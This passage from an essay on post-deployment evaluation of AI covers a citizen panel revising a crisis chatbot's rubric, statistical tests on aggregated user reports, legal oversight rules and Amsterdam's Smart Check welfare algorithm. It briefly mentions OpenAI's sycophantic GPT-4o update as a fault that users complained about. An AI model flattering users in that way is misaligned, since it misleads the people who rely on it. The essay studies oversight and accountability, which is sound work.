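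Lafont would use mini-publics to inform and provoke public debate, not to replace it. For the chatbot, that means publishing the evidence and the arguments on both sides, then asking a larger group of users to read them and say what they think. If most still object, the developer has a reason to reconsider, even if the panel was nearly unanimous.

### A session on the support chatbot

The people and figures in the following example are invented. Under the developer's current rubric, a reply to a suicidal user fails if it contains no crisis number. The developer wants to know whether it should.

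An outside organiser recruits a panel of 24: 12 people who have been through a suicidal crisis, six relatives of such people, three counsellors who receive the chatbot's referrals and three other users. An engineer, a psychiatrist and an ethicist attend both days but cannot vote. The panel may add one question of its own. It can change the rubric only if at least 16 members agree, including at least half of those who have been through a crisis. Everyone knows these rules in advance.

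The members first read ten conversations and vote privately. Fourteen want to keep the rule and ten want to drop it.

The engineer reports that 12 percent of users close the app after a reply that opens with a number, compared with 5 percent after one that opens with a question. She adds that the two groups may have differed from the start and she doesn't know what happened to those who left. A former patient says she read the number as a goodbye. A father replies that his son sent only one message, so anything in a second reply would have come too late.

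The ethicist points out that nearly everyone wants the user to get the number, and that they disagree only about whether it must come at once. A counsellor suggests scoring the first two replies together. The psychiatrist objects that a user who has pills beside her can't wait, and the panel adds an exception. The panel's own question is why the rubric gives no credit for finding out whether the user wants anyone told.

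| Criterion | Old rubric, first reply only | New rubric, first two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis number | 5, essential | 5, essential by the second reply, or in the first if the user has the means to hand |
| Asks whether the user is safe | 4 | 4 |
| Responds to what she wrote | 2 | 2 |
| Asks whether she wants anyone told | 0 | 3 |
| Reads like a stock notice | −2 | −2 |

If the chatbot's first reply is warm and its second gives the number and asks whom the user would like to tell, the two replies together score 5 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 14. A stock notice followed by a goodbye scores 3, and a warm conversation that never gives the number still fails.

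The panel adopts the new rubric by 18 votes to 6 in a private ballot. The former patients vote 10 to 2 in favour, the counsellors 2 to 1 and the other users 3 to 0, while the relatives split 3 to 3.

The six write a dissent arguing that some users will leave after the first reply and never see the number. They want the old rule to stay until the app shows a crisis button on every screen. Two weeks later, the designers answer in writing that they accept the new rubric and will build the button, which will take three months. They decline to keep the old rule until then, because they think the risk of driving users away is greater, but they admit their evidence is weak. They publish the dissent beside the rubric and agree to count how many users leave before seeing the number.

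## Who can act on a verdict once the system is in use?

After the panel adopted the new rubric, the designers agreed to track the share of users who leave before they see the crisis number. Suppose that three months later the share is 9 percent, twice what they had expected. By then the panel has stopped meeting. Its members can't check the records, and the rubric stays in force until the developer changes it.

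### What changes after release

People start using a system for things its evaluators never tested. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT by topic and tracked each topic from the end of 2022 to November 2025. Questions about basic use declined. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise in May 2024, just after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Someone who evaluated ChatGPT only as a writing aid in 2023 would not have tested it for these uses.

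The developer also changes the system, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update in April 2025. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, describes users who experienced updates as damage to a relationship. Some of them couldn't reach anyone at the company and moved to another service. In a few other posts, people worried that such chatbots could expose minors to explicit content, so some people may want an update as a safeguard even though others see it as damage.

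Some harms also build up too slowly for a test of single replies to detect. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) point out that the psychological effects linked to over-reliance on chatbots come from many conversations. The panel's rubric covers only two replies, so it can't detect such effects. Schwartz and colleagues therefore end their six-stage evaluation process with continuous monitoring from the point of view of people outside the development team. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly says that people can only really establish unequal treatment once it has happened.

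### Four powers

An evaluator may have the power to see how the system behaves, to publish what she finds, to demand an answer from whoever runs it, and to stop the system. The six members who voted against the new rubric would need the first power to learn about the 9 percent, the second to tell other users, the third to make the designers explain themselves, and the fourth to bring back the old rule.

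People often have one of these powers without another. Many countries have laws that let people request government records, but The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that the laws work badly when a private company has built the algorithm. The campaign group EPIC asked US agencies about a fraud-detection system from a company called Pondera. Many agencies never replied, which is illegal. Some sent contracts that listed tests of the system but didn't include the results.

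Being able to object to a system also does not mean being able to stop it. From 2014 the Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI, which combined personal data from many databases to find possible welfare fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State both raised major objections, but the government went ahead anyway. Civil rights activists then took the matter to court and won (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

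The power to shut a system down is the most dangerous one to give a panel, because a shutdown can also hurt people. If a panel could switch off the support chatbot, a user at three in the morning might find nothing in its place. It is easier to justify letting a panel suspend one rule or order a return to the previous version, like the one OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

### Turning single reports into evidence

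The user whose sister got the unwanted call knows what happened to her, but not whether it happens to other people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people affected by a particular system report bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outside body.

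Most existing schemes don't combine users' reports about a single system. Public databases of AI incidents tend to collect news stories about any AI system, and companies that pay people to find bugs usually deal with each bug separately. Social media worked as a rough reporting system for the sycophantic GPT-4o because so many users complained about the same thing that OpenAI noticed. But that fault affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. If the support chatbot misread only messages in Tamil, the complaints would be unlikely to go viral.

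#### The statistical idea

A raw count of reports is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how many people suffered the same harm and said nothing. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, instead compare a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of the users, μ₀. The administrator chooses a factor β and raises an alarm if the evidence shows that

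μ > βμ₀.

Suppose 10 percent of the support chatbot's users are teenagers. With β = 1.5, the administrator wants an alarm if teenagers send more than 15 percent of the reports.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who runs an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually be misled by a lucky streak. One of the paper's methods avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. In a simplified version, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each report from a teenager multiplies it by 1 + (1 − 0.15) = 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If teenagers really send 15 percent of the reports, the bet is fair, because on average a report multiplies the stake by

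0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.

Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 100. The administrator can therefore check as often as she likes and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 100. If she watches five groups this way, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5 percent. If teenagers actually send 30 percent of the reports, the stake grows by about 7 percent per report and typically passes 100 after about 65 reports.

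An alarm alone does not show that the chatbot harms teenagers more often, because they may just be more likely to report harm. If teenagers send at most *b* times as many reports per harmful incident as users in general, their risk is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.5 and *b* = 1.25, that is 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, so they suffer harm at least 20 percent more often than average. With *b* = 2, the lower bound is only 0.75, so the alarm does not show that their risk is above average.

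Dai and colleagues tried their tests on American reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With β = 2, the betting method would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. The researchers already knew that young men were at higher risk, so the result shows how fast the method works once somebody suspects the right illness.

They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using records of real applications. They wanted to detect a specific harm, the refusal of people whose debts were low for their income. When every refused applicant complained, the betting method needed an average of 519 reports to raise an alarm with β = 1.2, but 9,977 with β = 1.8. When people in worse financial shape complained more often, the alarm came sooner, but the group it identified had suffered less of this harm, so a quick alarm doesn't prove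 that a reporting system works well.

This method, though modest, also requires the administrator to know who uses the system. If the developer doesn't know how many of its users are teenagers, or won't say, an outside body has complaints but no user figures to compare them with.

#### Posts and feedback forms

An administrator can also look for patterns in what people write for one another. In the r/ChatGPT study, Dai and colleagues tested a monitoring method that raises an alarm when a topic becomes much more common than before. If anyone had been running it, the method would have detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect.

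Reddit's users are younger, more often male and white, and better educated than the general population, and they choose what to post about. The study can't show how common emotional use was or prove that GPT-4o caused the increase. But the number of people who use a system in a particular way is a poor guide to how much that use matters to them. An OpenAI study put messages about companionship and emotional issues at 1.9 percent of the total, but in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 posts complaining about the change, or 30 percent, involved emotional use.

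The most obvious place to complain is inside the product. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines the feedback tools of 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several eBay features. The tools were often hard to find or unclearly worded, and their designers had often paid little attention to what users might gain from giving feedback. The researchers, two of whom work at eBay, then built a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users.

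A better form would bring in better reports, but the person who fills it in would still have none of the four powers. She wouldn't learn whether others had reported the same thing, and the company, which has a stake in keeping its product on sale, would decide whether to publish anything or reply. An outside administrator could at least publish any pattern in the reports. The users in *Technically Love* who left had only the power to stop the system for themselves.

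### Contesting a machine's moral decision

Even if calls to relatives usually help, the woman whose sister got one may have been wronged. She needs a way to challenge the decision in her own case. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, lists five grounds for challenging systems that claim to make moral decisions. Applied to the call, they might look like this:

| Ground | The user's complaint |
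|---|---|
| Ethical | The chatbot revealed a secret that was hers to keep |
| Epistemological | It didn't know that her sister had threatened her before |
| Explainable | Nobody can tell her why it judged her to be in danger |
| Empirical | The decision seemed sound, but the call made things worse |
| Evaluative | Nobody could step in and cancel the call |

Aijaz considers the last ground the most important, because she thinks human decisions must take precedence over a machine's. That principle doesn't settle which human should decide. If the user could always cancel the call, the rule wouldn't protect the people it is meant for, who have taken pills and want no one to know. If only a counsellor could cancel it, the user would depend on someone being on duty.

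The list is useful because each ground needs different evidence and a different repair. A missing fact about the sister can be fixed by asking users a question when they sign up, while an unexplained risk score needs a better record of the decision. But nobody is obliged to hear a complaint just because it fits one of the grounds. Aijaz acknowledges that legal routes are unclear, that people usually contest a system only after its release, and that in fields such as healthcare there may be no time to contest it. She adds that a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a whole community, which is a good reason to keep individual complaints and look for patterns in them.

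### Representatives and resident assessors

Most people who could contest a decision won't have the time or knowledge to do it. Anna Lenhart suggests giving them trained representatives in *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). She models this on a US Food and Drug Administration programme that has for decades recruited and trained patients to take part in decisions about medicines, such as what a clinical trial should measure and which risks are worth taking.

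Lenhart proposes that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, try such representatives when it buys AI systems for decisions about matters such as housing or jobs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would try them in its standards work. Before the government signed a contract, someone who had lost a housing voucher through a clerical error might ask how a tenant could correct the data.

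It is good to involve people before the agency buys a system, because refusing to buy it is much easier than withdrawing it later. They can also ask whether the agency needs the system at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many American state leaders skip that question and go straight to how they will use AI. But a representative who can only advise has no power to stop a purchase, and Lenhart recognises the danger of participation for show. The simplest protection would be to make the agency answer a representative's written objection before it signs the contract.

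Evaluators with technical training have recently gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

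These assessors can see far more than a user or a journalist, and they have some, though limited, power to publish. Some secrecy is reasonable, but delaying a report can do a lot of damage when a flaw is already hurting people. If the flaw harms 200 users a day and the company doesn't repair it, holding back the report for 30 days means 6,000 more people are harmed before the public can find out.

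Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison fits their access well but their authority less well. Bank examiners work for a public regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, while the METR staff are there by agreement with the company. The METR staff are also experts in AI, not people whom the system has affected.

### What the law requires

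Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system and for how long, whom it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do. They must also explain how people will oversee it and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market and update the assessment if the facts change.

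The duty was set to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it, along with the other rules for such systems, to 2 December 2027.

An organisation can meet its duty under Article 27 without consulting affected people, although the Act's preamble suggests involving them where appropriate. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account, and Article 87 protects people who report breaches. The authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, so a complaint can lead to a ban, but the people who complain don't control the process.

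An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers US federal agencies' own use of AI. For systems with a high impact on people's rights or safety, agencies must seek and use feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, keep monitoring the system, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

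The memorandum doesn't apply to a private company's chatbot. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology does address private companies, but following it is voluntary. It recommends that users and affected communities be able to report problems and appeal outcomes. Frik and colleagues say that such guidance sets goals without explaining in any detail how to build a usable feedback tool.

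### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In March 2022 a council that represented welfare recipients told the city of Amsterdam to stop developing an algorithm. The city stopped 20 months later, after trying it on real applicants.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and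 earlier benefits, to estimate which applications needed a closer look. Staff chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect.

#### What the council said

In autumn 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled, "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" After the council criticized the plan, the team reduced the number of variables and removed age.

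The council still advised the city to abandon the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site run by the city, the council's members thought the model would add little and would harm citizens' fundamental rights. They also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so they considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data in this way.

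The arithmetic supports their concern. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a check catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would flag 24 applications that are fraudulent and 97 that are not. Smart Check also looked for other serious errors, which are more common than fraud, so its record should have been better than this.

The team had accepted the council's objections to particular variables but not its objection to the project. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved Smart Check. De Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, since a few years earlier the national government had wrongly accused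 nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

#### What the tests measured

The city first ran the model on applications it had already received. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model:

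| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it had flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and by the second, it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a sensible choice, but a moral one. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, later complained that the many protocols had obscured moral questions like this. She and her colleagues learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

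Staff then changed the weight that training gave to past cases involving people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The gap between these groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In spring and summer 2023, the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 new applications.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

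The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their code and the combined figures. But privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to do this honestly, and they saw no sign that it hadn't.

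#### Who stopped it

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it that month, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council had seen a good deal of the system, put its verdict in writing and won some changes, but it couldn't stop the pilot. A veto in March 2022 would have saved part of the money and spared some applicants a needless investigation. But without the project, the city might not have learned that its caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. It found this by comparing them with the model while developing Smart Check.

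Giving the Participation Council the power to delay the project would have been a reasonable compromise. If its objection had sent the project to the elected city council for a vote, politicians would have debated it a year before the pilot instead of after it.

The unfairness continued after the pilot ended, because the city went back to the caseworkers. Van der Vliet said her group had always maintained that the old process discriminated. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by 2025. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so it could no longer press for the report.

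The public record is also out of date. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, marks the model as out of use. But its text, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than a staff member at judging which applications need investigation. That was the city's hope before the pilot, and the entry does not report what happened in the pilot.

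### Who may consent to a live test?

The first test of Smart Check couldn't hurt the applicants, but it didn't show how the adjusted model would treat new ones. The pilot showed more, but an applicant whom the model wrongly flagged could face questions about her private life and wait longer for money she needed.

*A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* expresses this choice as a formula. The value of a test *a* is

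U(a) = E[information] − Σ wⱼ E[harmⱼ] − E[cost],

where E means the amount the evaluators expect, each *j* is a kind of harm, such as a loss of privacy or unfair treatment, and wⱼ is the weight they give it. The framework's main example of a harmful test is Tesla's trials of self-driving technology on Californian roads, which drew criticism after several crashes. Other people on the road bore some of the risk, whether or not they had any interest in the car.

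The formula helps evaluators notice harms they might otherwise leave out, but it can hide who suffers them. A test that takes an hour from each of 1,000 people does as much total harm as one that takes 100 hours from each of ten people, and most of us would want to know who those ten are. The people who run the test also choose the weights, unless someone makes them share that decision.

Adding up the harms doesn't show whether anyone agreed to bear them. A person can accept a risk for herself if she understands it and can refuse without losing something she needs. Amsterdam's applicants couldn't do that, because they needed the income and the city put every new application through the model. A woman in a suicidal crisis can't sensibly weigh the terms of an experiment either. The support chatbot's developer could ask users for consent when they sign up, while they are calm, and give those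 who refuse the normal service. But the sister who might get a call at midnight wouldn't be asked, because she hasn't signed up.

A panel of former patients could refuse a trial on behalf of people like them, or set conditions for it. Its approval carries less weight than its refusal, because the panel can't waive another patient's right to refuse. An elected council has a better claim to approve a trial that people can't avoid, since voters can remove its members. It should still have to show that no safer test would answer the question. A private company has no such mandate, so it should test on past or simulated conversations first, and then only on people who have agreed.

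Whoever approves a live test should decide beforehand what would end it. For example, if the developer wants to compare the old rubric with the new one on consenting users, it could agree to stop if users under the new rubric are more than twice as likely to leave without seeing the crisis number. Somebody outside the product team should watch the figures as they come in and be able to end the trial immediately without the team's permission.
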